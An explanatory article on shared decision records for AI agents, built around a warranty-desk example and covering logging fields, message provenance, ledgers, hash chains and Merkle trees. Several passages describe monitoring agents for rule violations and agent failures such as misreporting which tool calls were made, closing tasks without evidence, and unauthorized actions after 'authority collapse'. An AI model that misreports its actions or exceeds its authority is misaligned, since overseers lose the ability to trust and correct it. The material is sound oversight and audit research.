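# Shared decision records for AI agents: logging context, reasoning and messages so that past decisions can be traced and compared

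## What is a shared decision record?

A shared decision record is an entry that describes one decision by an AI agent and the grounds for it, kept in a store that other agents and their human overseers can read. An agent here is a language model that uses tools over several steps, such as querying a database or sending a message, and uses the result of each step in the next. The entry contains the context (the information the agent had), the decision principle (the rule or value it applied, with its version), the rationale (the reasons it stated) and links to the sources. The outcome is added later. These records matter most when agents work for days or in groups, because a language model does not by itself retain anything from one session to the next.

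A company that sells household appliances might use three AI agents on its warranty desk. An intake agent reads incoming claims and collects receipts, photographs and service history. A deciding agent approves or denies each claim under the company's warranty policy. A reviewing agent checks a sample of the decisions and answers complaints. All three read from and write to one shared store. A human supervisor, who must approve any exception to the policy, can read it too. In March, a customer claims for a washing machine that is 25 months old and has a 24-month warranty. The policy goes by the date of the written claim, so the claim is late, but the intake agent finds that the customer phoned about the fault in month 23. The deciding agent proposes an exception, the supervisor approves it and the company pays.

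### Why an agent forgets

At each call, a language model reads a text, the context, and writes a continuation. The context window limits the length of this text. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) describes the calls as stateless, meaning independent of one another, whereas an agent's decisions ideally form a sequence. The software around the model therefore has to put the earlier turns and their results back into the context at every call. When this history outgrows the window, the software has to drop some of the text. A new session starts with no history.

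A survey of agent memory by Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, puts the same point in a formula. At step *t* the agent's action is a draw from a probability distribution:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \mathcal{I}, o_t, m_t), \qquad m_t = \mathrm{Retrieve}(\mathcal{M}, o_t)$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's frozen parameters, *I* for its standing instructions, *o* for what it currently observes, and *m* for whatever it retrieves from a memory *M* outside the model. Past reasoning can affect the action only if it reaches one of those inputs. Suppose that in June a second customer files a late claim for a dishwasher after an earlier phone call. The deciding agent has the policy in its instructions and observes the new claim, but neither includes the March exception. Unless the agent retrieves that exception from *M*, it may well deny the claim.

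*Context Lake* (2026) points out that a model's parameters cannot store explicit facts about the current world or be corrected one fact at a time, and that one running agent cannot see another's working context. This makes it harder for agents to work in a group. The reviewing agent at the warranty desk cannot see what the deciding agent took into account, even if both run on the same model at the same time. A longer context window helps an agent within a session, but it does not let other agents see that context.

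### Log, memory and decision record

A log is a time-ordered list of what a system did. If the entries from one run are linked to show which step led to which, they form a trace. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, sorts the contents of logs into execution context, inputs and results, runtime metadata, reasoning and permission information. The reasoning may include the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer. Both this text and the rationale in a decision record may differ from what caused the decision.

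Memory is a looser term, which *Memorix* (2026) applies to any state that survives across an agent's turns and sessions, including snapshots of files the agent has read, intermediate results and tool outputs. Memory is shared when several agents can read and write it. Luo and colleagues distinguish raw storage, which keeps each run as a sequence of observations and actions, from lessons that a model later draws from those runs. Both are meant to help agents act better next time, so designers have a reason to delete entries that could make them act worse. Luo and colleagues cite recent research finding that letting memory grow without limit harms performance, because errors spread through it and outdated entries can still look relevant to new tasks.

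A decision record covers a single decision and keeps the reasons for it together with who authorized it. The log of the washing-machine claim might contain all the facts, but spread over forty entries that somebody has to piece together. The phone call might be in one entry, the policy text in another and the supervisor's agreement in a third. A memory might hold the useful advice to check phone records before denying a late claim, but no longer show who allowed the exception or for what case.

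| | Activity log | Agent memory | Decision record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To establish what happened | To help with the next task | To establish what the desk decided, on what grounds and by whose authority |
| Example from the warranty desk | Intake agent searched phone records and found a call in month 23 | Check phone records before denying a late claim | Claim paid as an exception to policy version 3, on the strength of the month-23 call; supervisor approved |
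| When circumstances change | The entry stays as it was | Software or an agent may rewrite or delete the entry | A later decision supersedes the entry: it points back to the old one, which stays readable |

One database can hold all of these, and text that starts in the log can end up in a decision record. Logs and decision records usually go into append-only storage, where writers can add entries but not change or remove them.

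### Auditing, reuse and comparison

One reason the warranty desk might want its records is auditing. Suppose an accountant asks in May why the company paid for a machine that was out of warranty. The payment system holds only an amount and a date. The provenance of each fact (who or what produced it, and from which source) is in the decision record, so she can follow the link to the phone call and confirm that it took place. If the log is complete enough, she could also replay the case, either by rebuilding what the agents could see in March or by running the claim through the deciding agent again.

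The June dishwasher claim shows why reusing a past decision is appealing. If the store supplies the March decision as a precedent (a past decision shown to an agent that is deciding a similar case), the agent need not work out again whether a phone call counts as notice, and the supervisor may not have to either. But if the March decision was a mistake, the desk repeats it with less thought than it gave the first time.

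The same model sometimes approves and sometimes denies borderline claims, so comparing its decisions requires many records. A supervisor who reviews a year of late claims can see whether customers with similar facts got similar answers, and whether the pattern shifted when the company changed its policy or replaced the model. She can only do this if the records state the same things in the same form. No single format will suit everyone equally well, because an auditor mostly wants detail, while an agent looking for a precedent needs a record short enough to fit in its context.

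### Where the idea comes from

The shared store goes back to the blackboard systems of early artificial intelligence. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes a program from Carnegie Mellon University that interpreted connected speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary and got 90 percent of its test sentences right. It was made up of independent programs called knowledge sources, which did jobs such as recognising words or parsing phrases. They communicated through a global database called the blackboard. A knowledge source posted a hypothesis, such as a possible word, with the stretch of time it covered and a credibility rating. This change could trigger other knowledge sources whose conditions it met. The blackboard held the intermediate state of the work and carried the messages between the programs.

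Any knowledge source could also change a hypothesis already on the blackboard, which suits work in progress but is a poor way to keep a history. *AISAC* (Bhattacharya and Som, 2025) describes an assistant for scientists at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The system deliberately revives the Hearsay-II pattern as a workspace that agents can edit, and it records every delegation, tool call and retrieval in a separate trace that cannot be changed.

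The interest in reasons comes from research on design. Horst Rittel held that planning problems are "wicked", meaning that they have no definitive formulation or measure of success, and that people who see the problem differently will arrive at different solutions. Design then becomes a matter of argument. *Design Rationale*, a 2006 conference paper by Horner and Atwood, describes Rittel's Issue Based Information System (IBIS) as a way to structure that argument. Other researchers later developed their own schemes, including a notation that sets out questions, options and criteria.

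Software developers adopted a much lighter format, the architecture decision record, which Michael Nygard described in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). It is a numbered text file of one or two pages with a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences. If the team reverses a decision, it keeps the old file and marks it as superseded. Nygard wanted to help newcomers to a project who find a puzzling past decision with no explanation and must either accept or reverse it blindly. A team that accepts too many decisions this way becomes afraid to change anything, while reversing one may damage something it protected. His evidence was modest. Over a few months, six to ten developers had passed through projects that used the format, and all of them said they appreciated the context. *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), on the software writer Martin Fowler's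 website, credits Nygard with the term but not with the idea of a decision log, and recommends that each record also list the serious alternatives and state how confident its writers are.

Precedent is a much older idea, from the common law. A common-law court follows an earlier ruling by a higher court on the same point, or explains which difference in the facts sets the new case apart. Written reasons make this possible, because a verdict alone doesn't show which facts mattered. The word has a weaker meaning for agents, because a past decision binds an agent only as far as its instructions tell it to follow past decisions.

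### The cost of writing reasons down

Design-rationale research also raised the objection that the work of recording decisions falls on people who gain little from it. *Why CSCW Applications Fail* (Grudin, 1988) found that much software for group work failed because some people had to do extra work while others got the benefit. An automatic meeting scheduler, for example, helps the manager who calls the meeting, but it works only if all the subordinates keep electronic calendars that they would not otherwise use. The Design Rationale Group (2010) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described the same problem for designers, who already know why the design is the way it is, so writing it down mostly helps whoever comes later.

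Horner and Atwood add that people also leave reasons out on purpose, because others might use them against the author or because they have been working around the official procedure and would rather not document it. They also cite Karsenty's study of design evaluation meetings, in which questions about rationale were by far the most frequent kind and the design documents answered only 41 percent of them. *Design rationale* (2008), an article on the state of the research, found that after more than 30 years it was still uncertain whether rationale is worth the effort of collecting it, and noted that many of the projects had received little or no empirical evaluation.

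Agents change this calculation because writing takes them little effort and they don't get bored. Coding agents already write a great deal. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) counted 3,033 interactions with documentation and classed 1,401 of them as writing or updating and 1,344 as retrieval, though plans and working notes are not the same as reasons for decisions. The Argonne system requires an agent to give a rationale with every tool call. *AssumptionMiner* (2026), which is modelled on architecture decision records, generates a record for each small assumption an agent makes while writing code. There are too many of these assumptions for anyone to document by hand. Agents may also narrow Grudin's gap between those who do the work and those who benefit, since the agent that makes and records a decision can be the one that later needs the record.

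That answers only the part of the objection about the labour of writing. Horner and Atwood also warned that reducing the writer's work often shifts it to the reader, who then faces incomplete or inaccurate reasons. A store with an entry for every minor assumption seems likely to have the same effect. Someone still has to judge which events count as decisions. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), a memory layer for coding agents, captures conversations automatically but treats decisions as "curation, not automatic capture". An agent records a decision by giving an explicit command, with a rationale and a link to the source event.

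Automatic capture also doesn't make people's reasons easier to collect. If the supervisor at the warranty desk allows an exception over the phone, the agents can record the exception but not her reason, which she may want to keep vague. People who write out a decision often discover that they disagree about it, and automatic capture can remove that benefit. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) deliberately brings back some of the effort. Its agent asks the programmer to make design decisions explicitly and keeps the answers in a record that both can edit, so that the programmer does not simply approve the agent's plans without scrutiny.

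### "Decision traces" and "context graphs"

Much recent business talk about decision records uses the terms "decision trace" and "context graph", which spread from an essay by the venture investors Jaya Gupta and Ashu Garg of Foundation Capital. *Context Graphs Turn Decisions Into Data*, a summary by Phoenix, dates the essay to 22 December 2025. *AI's trillion-dollar opportunity*, the version in Garg's newsletter, distinguishes rules from decision traces. Rules specify what should happen in general, while a decision trace captures how a rule applied in one case, under which policy version, with whose approval and on what precedent. A decision trace is therefore a decision record, whereas engineers use "trace" to mean linked log entries. A context graph forms as many decision traces link up across customers, policies and time. The essay explicitly distinguishes this graph from the model's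 chain of thought.

The essay's main example resembles the washing-machine claim. An agent proposes a 20 percent discount on a contract renewal, although policy caps discounts at 10 percent unless someone approves an exception for poor service. The agent finds three serious outages, an open complaint with a threat to cancel, and a similar exception from the previous quarter. The finance department approves the discount, but the customer database records only the 20 percent figure.

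Garg then argues that only the software that runs the agents has the inputs, the policy and the approval together at the moment of decision, because customer databases overwrite past states with the current one and data warehouses receive their data after the decision. This is technically sound as far as it goes, since capturing an input when an agent uses it is easier than reconstructing it afterwards. Garg concludes that start-ups have a structural advantage over established vendors, and adds that records of decisions may become the next trillion-dollar platforms. These commercial claims are forecasts from a firm that makes money by backing start-ups, and Garg supports them with descriptions of four young companies rather than measurements.

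Forrester's *We’ve Been Building The Foundation For 40 Years*, a reply from a technology research firm, disputes the premise that this information was never captured. Atlassian, which makes work-tracking software, already extracts motives and decisions from its customers' records, and incident-analysis tools reconstruct who escalated what to whom, and why. Forrester argues that the traces exist but are scattered, which favours established vendors that already know how a company's systems fit together. It also considers storing the traces easier than keeping them accurate, which takes continuing work by people with the authority to mark a decision as no longer valid. If nobody does that work, agents learn from outdated precedents.

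## What should each entry contain?

Both the accountant in May and the deciding agent in June depend on what the warranty desk wrote down in March. The desk could record its decision on the washing machine like this:

| Field | Entry | Question it lets a later reader answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Decision 412, 16 March 2026, 11:06 | Which decision is this, and when did the desk make it? |
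| Context | Bought 10 February 2024; 24-month warranty ended 10 February 2026; written claim arrived 12 March 2026; note of a phone call on 12 January 2026 about a machine that would not drain; no technician's report yet | What did the desk know at the time? |
| Options | Pay (chosen). Deny as late: rejected, because the customer reported the fault within the warranty period. Wait for the technician: rejected, because the customer has no working machine | What else did the desk consider? |
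| Principle | Warranty policy, version 3: clause 4 (written claim within 24 months) and clause 9 (a supervisor may allow exceptions) | Which rule applied, and in which wording? |
| Rationale | The customer gave notice in time and only the written form was late | Why this option? |
| Decision | Pay for the repair, up to 310 euros, as an exception to clause 4 | What did the company commit itself to? |
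| Authority | Deciding agent (release 14) proposed; warranty supervisor approved at 11:05 | Who had the power to decide this? |
| Messages | 88, intake agent to deciding agent; 91, deciding agent to supervisor; 92, supervisor's reply | Who told whom what? |
| Sources | Receipt; phone note 5571; policy file, version 3 | Where can a reader check the facts? |
| Uncertainty | The phone note has no serial number, so the call may have been about another machine. The agent's own estimate that it was this one: 80 percent | How sure was the desk, and about what? |
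| Outcome (separate entry 431, 24 March, pointing to 412) | Technician replaced a blocked drain pump for 290 euros; the fault matches the phone note | What followed? |

The outcome has its own entry because nobody knew it on 16 March. Adding it to the original entry would make the desk look better informed than it was that day.

### What goes missing without each field

Without a context field, the accountant might assume that the desk had relied on the technician's report that supports the payment, when the desk had actually decided eight days before the report existed. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes a format called the Agent Execution Record, which lists what entered the agent's context window but not what the agent could have looked up and didn't. The format does keep the search query, so a reader can run it again and see what else was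 available.

Context and principle need separate fields, because a wrong payment can have several causes. The phone note may have been wrong, the agent may have misread clause 9, or the payment system may have sent the wrong amount. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026) recommends the separation because it lets a reader trace a failure to the context, the decision policy or the execution. *Work Agents* (2026) adds that later steps can check whether the basis of a decision still holds. For example, if the company later corrects the date of the phone call, the desk can look up which decisions relied on the old date.

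Without the options, a reader can't tell whether the desk considered a denial. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) points out that when a choice is made inside a long reasoning trace, somebody has to identify the alternatives and the criterion before judging it. Vispute and Kadam also give each rejected option a pointer to the step that ruled it out. In their example, an agent investigating a database failure rejects a network split as the cause on the grounds that all the machines were reachable, and points to its first step. But that step only looked up the machines' names in DNS to get their network addresses, which doesn't test whether the machines respond. A reader can notice that the step doesn't support the rejection only because of the pointer.

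Each entry should include the version number of the principle it cites, because the principle may later change. Suppose the company issues version 4 in April, under which a phone call counts as notice. If the March record cited only "clause 4", the deciding agent in June could apply the new version and take the March payment for a routine one, when it was an exception that needed a supervisor.

The context lists facts without showing which mattered. If the customer had also bought six other appliances, a reader without the rationale couldn't tell whether the desk paid because of the phone call or to keep a good customer. Those two reasons could lead to different answers on the June dishwasher. Vispute and Kadam argue that nobody can reliably recover such reasons afterwards from what the agent did. Two runs of their database agent might make the same check, one because the agent is working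 down a list and the other because it recognised a code in the error message. They therefore have the agent write down its intent, observation and inference at each step. Like any rationale, these may differ from the actual cause.

Without the authority field, the reviewing agent could not tell whether the deciding agent was allowed to make an exception or exceeded its powers. This kind of information is commonly lost when software rewrites memories. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes "authority collapse", in which a memory system keeps a claim but drops the limits that the source placed on its use. This happened in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

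Without the link to phone note 5571, the accountant would have only the agent's summary of the call. A link is more useful if it also gives its type. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, distinguishes evidence that supports a claim from evidence that contradicts it. If the record left out the missing serial number, the agent in June would treat the connection between the call and the machine as established, and the record would show no doubt for the technician's finding to settle. An estimate of 80 percent is of little use unless the reader knows who made it and how. *LDP* (2026), a proposed protocol for delegating work between agents, stores the method next to the score, and in its sample the method is "self-report".

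### One entry or several

The table puts the whole decision into one entry. *Workflow as Knowledge* (Quinto, Rozzi and Zanitti, 2026) instead splits a decision into linked records of different types. A context snapshot holds the material that was visible when the decision was made, an inference record holds a model's judgement, and an approval record holds a person's permission or refusal. A panel record holds the motion, options and arguments of a structured discussion. Dependency links connect each record to the ones it relied on.

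Quinto and colleagues also separate what software computes from what a model judges. Software can calculate that the written claim arrived 30 days after the warranty ended, using two dates that anyone can check. Whether the phone call was about this machine is a judgement from an incomplete note, so it needs its own record with its own context. If somebody later overturns that judgement, the desk can supersede that one record and recompute whatever depended on it. The boundary is not always obvious, and Quinto and colleagues want the workflow's designer to choose openly which side a step falls on.

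One conceptual proposal, which has not been implemented or tested, uses the review of a single claim in a draft article as its example. Software checks that the claim has the required fields and a source reference, and a model then classifies it as weakly supported. The article's author sends the claim to a panel, which defers it until someone has done more work on the sources. The final record links to the context, the model's classification, the author's choice and the panel's discussion. Separate records should help when many decisions rely on one judgement, but a small desk with one supervisor may find a single page easier to read.

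### Linking messages to a decision

For each of the three messages behind the March decision, the log should record the sender, the receiver, the time, the exact text and what the sender delegated. The intake agent handed over the whole claim for a decision, while the deciding agent asked the supervisor only for permission to depart from clause 4. The supervisor did not check the receipt, and later readers should not assume from her approval that she did.

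It is harder to record what the receiver had seen. Suppose message 91 mentioned the January call but left out the missing serial number. The supervisor then approved a stronger case than the agent had, and a copy of the message is enough to show this. Attachments are less clear, because the receiver may never have opened them. The log can show whether an attachment's text entered an agent's context, but for the supervisor it can show at most that she opened the file.

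These links also guard against counting the same evidence twice. The intake agent and the deciding agent both state that the customer called in January, but the deciding agent was only repeating message 88, and both statements are based on one phone note.

Protocols for communication between agents differ in how much of this information they carry. *LDP* labels each result with the model that produced it, the model's version, its confidence and whether a check took place. According to *LDP*, the A2A protocol provides only the task's completion status. *PCM* (2026) gives the example of an agent that asks another to refund $120 on an order. A signature proves who sent the request but not that the sender's claims are true. A PCM message therefore includes the log records that support each claim, attested by a signing service that the sender does not control.

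### Evidence that governed the decision

An agent that searches a company's files may retrieve ten documents and list them all as sources. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, distinguishes the evidence that governed a decision from evidence that the agent merely retrieved. A document governs if it is in force, has authority and applies to the case. Let *G* be the set of governing documents and *C* the set that the agent cites as its grounds. The citations are sound if the agent cites nothing outside *G*. If the decision needs every governing document, they must also be complete:

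$$C \subseteq G \ \text{(sound)}, \qquad G \subseteq C \ \text{(complete)}$$

An agent can take the right action and still fail this test. If the March search returned a draft of policy version 4 and the deciding agent cited it, the payment would be the same, but the recorded justification would be a document that was not in force.

Salas calls this requirement decision provenance and adds two others. Execution provenance ties each task to independently checkable evidence that it was completed, so the agent's own claim that it finished is not enough. Change provenance records which decisions and tasks depend on a given rule or fact, so the organisation knows which work to redo when that rule or fact changes.

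To test decision provenance, Salas wrote five cases and 13 documents, including drafts, expired waivers and research notes, and ran each case three times with the model Phi-4. In the direct condition, the model chose an action and its citations in one call and was explicitly told to reject documents such as drafts. In the governed conditions, an extra call first selected the applicable documents, either for every case or only for cases the model had flagged.

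| Condition | Expected action | Runs citing a document that did not govern | Model calls (without the shared search planning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 15 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 15 |
| Governed, flagged cases only | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 21 |
| Governed, every case | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 26 |

All six errors in the direct condition came from the two cases that no document governed: a harmless change to the look of an internal tool and an unresolved proposal about biometric data. A record format should therefore let an agent enter "none" under principle, because an agent that has to cite something may cite an irrelevant principle. The experiment is small, and Salas acknowledges that it cannot separate the effect of the stored record from that of the extra model call.

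Salas ran similar tests of execution and change provenance on a made-up procedure for taking on a supplier. One of the procedure's six tasks lacked the required evidence. The direct version closed the case anyway in all three runs, while Salas's system, MATRIX, kept the task open in all three. In another test, a new version of a privacy rule affected only one task. MATRIX followed its dependency links and repeated only that task, while a control without such links repeated all six. Both ended up to date, but over three runs MATRIX repeated 3 tasks and the control 18. This saving follows almost directly from the set-up, because Salas supplied the dependencies and announced the change.

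Software that rejects any record with something missing can also reject complete records. Salas tested a completeness check on 30 synthetic case files, which separate model instances had prepared and reviewed. The check blocked all 23 incomplete files, but it also blocked all seven complete ones. It applied its author's definition of completeness without error, but that definition did not fit files from elsewhere.

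### What agent logs usually keep

Much of the material for a decision record has to come from the agents' logs. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* covers 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026, and compares methods of logging on ten criteria:

| Dimension | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Where to log | The run as a whole; single calls to models or tools; communication between agents or components |
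| What to log | Execution context; inputs and results; runtime metadata such as time and cost; reasoning; permissions |
| How to log | Instruments built into the agent's own software; interception at an outside boundary, such as the gateway to a tool |

Under the fairly strict definitions used here, a prompt and its response count as reasoning only if the agent set out a plan or a rationale, and an agent's identity doesn't count as permission information. Only 16 of the 90 studies appear in this comparison, because the others mainly deal with organising or analysing existing logs.

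The survey found that logging methods commonly keep inputs, outputs and runtime figures, but fewer keep reasoning or permissions. Software can read inputs and outputs off the running system, but somebody has to set up the agent to state its reasons and the log to link permissions to actions. The methods also capture exchanges between agents less consistently than activity within one agent. A log of an exchange must show how the two agents' actions relate, as well as what each agent did. A typical log at the warranty desk would therefore probably contain the phone note and the payment, but might lack the reason for the exception and the supervisor's authority to grant it. Software that later analyses the log can only infer missing reasons from what was recorded.

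Most methods record activity from inside the agent's software, where they can capture the agent's context only if the software exposes it. Intercepting activity from outside captures what internal recording misses, but with less context. Vispute and Kadam are among the few who combine the two. They compare the agent's own account with an independent log of its tool calls, which would reveal an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when it had queried Ashburn.

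### Full transcripts and short records

A full transcript of what the agents read and wrote leaves out less than any summary, but searching it takes a lot of computation. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short account could replace the transcript for checking old runs against a new rule. A model with 12 billion parameters wrote an account of each of 900 runs without knowing the rules, then checked each rule against the account alone. On the longest set of text transcripts, a check took about 2,100 tokens (the word fragments that models read), compared with about 30,000 for the transcript. Writing the account also takes tokens, so the method used more in total for a single check, but it broke even at two checks and used about a fifth as many tokens at eight.

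For most rules about recorded actions, checking short accounts instead of transcripts did not reduce accuracy. Nagarajan and colleagues measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that the checker gives a higher suspicion score to a run that broke the rule than to one that did not (0.5 is chance). The checker that read short accounts was significantly better than the one that read transcripts on four of eight sets of rules, and there was no significant difference on the others. On rules that combine several facts, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user had not mentioned, the score was 0.777 with short accounts and 0.706 with transcripts. Even a model with 31 billion parameters reached only 0.713 from the transcripts. The significant difference disappeared when the 12-billion-parameter model first listed the relevant actions in the transcript, which suggests that the transcript contained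 the evidence but the model had trouble finding it.

*Parsing the Stream* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.86 when answering questions about a run from a structured view, against 0.51 from the raw transcript. The structured view also gave it only a fifth to a seventh as much text to read. The test used only twelve transcripts, and its questions favoured the structured view, which had a field for each of the six answers.

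A record with fixed fields can still lose important details. Nagarajan and colleagues compared a detailed prose account with a form of seven set sections. The prose kept the recipient, amount or file together with its action in 71 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent for the form. One form reduced ten purchases to a single line and left out the amount needed to apply a spending rule. At the warranty desk, a field that reads "paid as exception" would satisfy the format but omit the 310-euro limit.

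The short accounts did worse where the evidence lay in long file contents or command outputs. On runs in which an agent operated a computer, they scored 0.770, against 0.896 for the transcripts. They also scored 0.127 lower on rules about what a message said, and caused false alarms when they left out whether the user or the agent had acted. A fact that the writer omits is missing from every later check, so Nagarajan and colleagues advise organisations to keep the transcripts as well, and to have a person read them before any decision with serious consequences. They did not test agents that try to hide evidence from the writer. Giving the model both texts rarely helped and lowered its accuracy on two sets of rules, so it seems better to link to the transcript than to paste it in.

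Agents also summarise their own history when it outgrows the context window, but these summaries are a poor substitute for a record. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reproduces a prompt from Anthropic for summarising "the state, next steps, learnings etc.", which does not mention the user's constraints. In tests in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, such summaries kept on average only 17 percent of those constraints.

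Salas compressed a history of about 25,000 tokens, which contained two corrections, into summaries of 400 or 800 tokens. A model that read these summaries recovered the second correction in 0, 1 or 7 of 40 runs, depending on the summariser. With entries looked up from the structured record, it succeeded in all 40. It did equally well when the same entries were turned into prose, so the format was not the reason. However, the looked-up entries were much longer than the summaries, at about 5,600 tokens, and in a later test by Salas the summaries kept the current facts. Limits still seem to need separate treatment. Most of the user's constraints survived when software extracted them in a separate pass and pinned them in place. The warranty desk could do the same by copying the 310-euro limit and the supervisor's conditions word for word into the record and letting the model summarise the rest.

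## How are entries stored, protected and corrected?

Software has to write decision 412 to the shared store, keep it intact for three months and find it again before the deciding agent can use the March exception in June. In the meantime, someone may discover that the phone note the decision was based on was wrong.

### Writing the entry

Programmers use *ESAA-Conversational* when they switch between coding agents from different companies, each of which keeps its conversations in a private log. Small scripts copy every visible message from those logs into one append-only file, with an identifier, the time, the speaker, the agent and the project folder. The copying uses no language model and therefore no tokens. Decisions go into the same file as a separate type of event, but only when an agent issues the "decide" command.

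At the warranty desk, messages 88, 91 and 92 would enter such a file automatically, but decision 412 would be there only if the agent that made it also recorded it. By 21 June 2026, the file from the tool's own development held 570 events, of which 562 were conversation turns, leaving at most eight decisions and tasks. The conversations may have contained few lasting decisions, or the agents may have failed to record most of them. The scripts also skip tool calls and hidden reasoning. If the supervisor approved exceptions by clicking a button instead of replying to a message, the file would not include her approval.

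### Rebuilding the state of a claim

An append-only file lists events, so software has to work out the current state by replaying the entries in order from an empty state. For the washing machine, a replay up to 16 March gives an approved exception with a limit of 310 euros and no technician's report. A replay up to 24 March gives a finished repair that cost 290 euros. A database that overwrites its status field would hold only the later version.

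*ESAA-Conversational* regenerates four summaries from the log after every write: the current state, the decisions, the open tasks and a handoff note for the next agent. Nobody edits these by hand. An agent that takes over reads the handoff note and requests part of the log, such as the last 20 messages from one agent or the events around a particular message. Version 1.1 has no verified way to rebuild all the summaries from scratch.

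### A single writer

If two agents write at the same moment, their entries may conflict. *ESAA-Conversational* uses a lock, which lets only one process write at a time. This keeps the file orderly but does not check whether the entries are compatible. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives an example with a $100,000 budget. One agent can spend $45,000 and another $60,000. Each sees only its own accounts, and each purchase fits the budget by itself, but together they exceed it by $5,000.

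In Sterling's design, Agentic Redux, agents can only propose changes. A central component, the meta-agent, has access to the whole shared state. It works out the state that a proposed change would produce and checks it against a fixed list of rules, called invariants. If the new state satisfies all of them, the meta-agent makes the change and logs its approval. Otherwise it refuses the proposal or escalates it to a person, and logs the reason. Each proposal it checks adds exactly one entry to the log. In the budget example, the meta-agent would approve the first purchase and refuse the second, and an auditor could see both decisions. A reviewer at the warranty desk could use the same kind of log to find out how often the deciding agent proposes exceptions that the rules forbid.

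Sterling developed the design for medical billing in Arizona, where the number of drug tests that the state's programme covers depends on how long a patient has been abstinent. In one example, a patient who has been abstinent for more than 90 days has a negative laboratory test on 23 March. Three days later a quick test finds opioids, and the clinic orders a second laboratory test. The relapse has moved him to a category in which the programme covers only one laboratory test every seven days, so it will not pay for the second. A billing agent that still has his old category would treat the second test as covered. The meta-agent has access to the new category and can refuse the claim.

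A supervising human can also write to the ledger, in the same format as the meta-agent, and may override the invariants. All other activity stops until the human decides, so that the decision applies to the current state. Sterling formally proves that the meta-agent never breaks an invariant and that the ledger is complete for every proposal the meta-agent judges. When a human makes changes, the invariants hold only if those changes also respect them.

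These proofs apply to a mathematical model of the software. Sterling acknowledges that real software has bugs and recommends a separate layer of monitoring. The system would also enforce a badly written invariant as strictly as a good one, and the design deliberately leaves that risk to the people who write the rules. A language model wrote about 90 percent of the text of the proofs. Sterling found errors in earlier versions and considers the final ones correct, but an independent check would make them more convincing.

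### Hash chains

Calling a file append-only does not stop an administrator from opening it and changing a number. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length. Changing a single character gives a completely different value, and with a good function nobody can find two texts that share one. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, use a chain to protect the decisions of agents that bargain over insurance and supplies:

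$$h_i = H(c_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here *c* is the content of entry *i*, *H* is the hash function, and the two bars mean that the software joins the content to the hash of the previous entry. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry. Suppose a log has five entries, and somebody changes the limit in entry 3 from 310 to 3,100 euros. A checker who recomputes the chain from the start gets these results:

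| Entry | Stored hash | Recomputed hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *h*₁ | *h*₁ | Match |
| 2 | *h*₂ | *h*₂ | Match |
| 3 | *h*₃ | *h*₃′, because the content changed | Mismatch |
| 4 | *h*₄ | *h*₄′, because its input includes *h*₃′ | Mismatch |
| 5 | *h*₅ | *h*₅′, because its input includes *h*₄′ | Mismatch |

A careful forger would also replace the last three stored hashes to make the chain look consistent. The checker therefore needs a copy of *h*₅ that the forger cannot alter. Roy and Singh periodically use a public blockchain to publish a hash covering the whole log. This protects only the entries that existed when the latest hash was published. If it was published between entries 2 and 3, the forger could still rewrite entries 3 to 5 without detection.

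### Merkle trees

With a hash chain, an accountant checking one early entry has to recompute every hash from that entry to the last published one. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash remains. It then publishes this hash, called the root.

With eight entries, the accountant can check entry 3 if she has the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. She hashes entry 3 herself, combines the result with these three hashes in the right order and compares the outcome with the published root. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. For 1,048,576 entries she needs 20:

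$$\log_2 1{,}048{,}576 = 20$$

If each hash is 32 bytes long, the proof takes up 640 bytes. She also doesn't need to read anybody else's claim.

Neither a hash chain nor a hash tree proves that an entry was true when it was written. If the customer phoned in month 25 and the intake agent wrote "month 23", the hashes will protect the wrong date. They also cannot reveal an omission, such as the deciding agent failing to record that the serial number was missing.

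### Grading the evidence

Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, proposes a record format with three grades of evidence, each of which includes the requirements of the one before:

| Grade | What a checker can establish | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Core | The record has the required structure, and its hash matches its content | Somebody may have invented the whole chain |
| Authenticated | The signature comes from a key that the checker accepts as the writer's | The writer may have lied or removed the latest entries |
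| Witnessed | An independent party recently signed the chain's length and latest hash, so nobody has cut off earlier entries since | Some events may never have entered the chain, and the witness may be dishonest |

A writer's key found only in the record does not count for the second grade, because a forger could include one too. If the checker's list shows that the writer's key is no longer valid, the record falls back to Core, regardless of its date. For the third grade, the witness must have a different identity and key from the writer, and the checker must accept the witness as independent. AIREP withholds the grade if the checker lacks the information for any of these tests.

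A high grade gives little information about how far a decision was carried out, so Abak uses four types of record. At the warranty desk, a Decision record would hold the choice to pay for the repair. A Control record would report that the desk sent the payment order or that the payment system received it, and an Execution record would report that the system paid. An Effect record would report that somebody saw the money arrive, and whether that observer was independent of the payment system.

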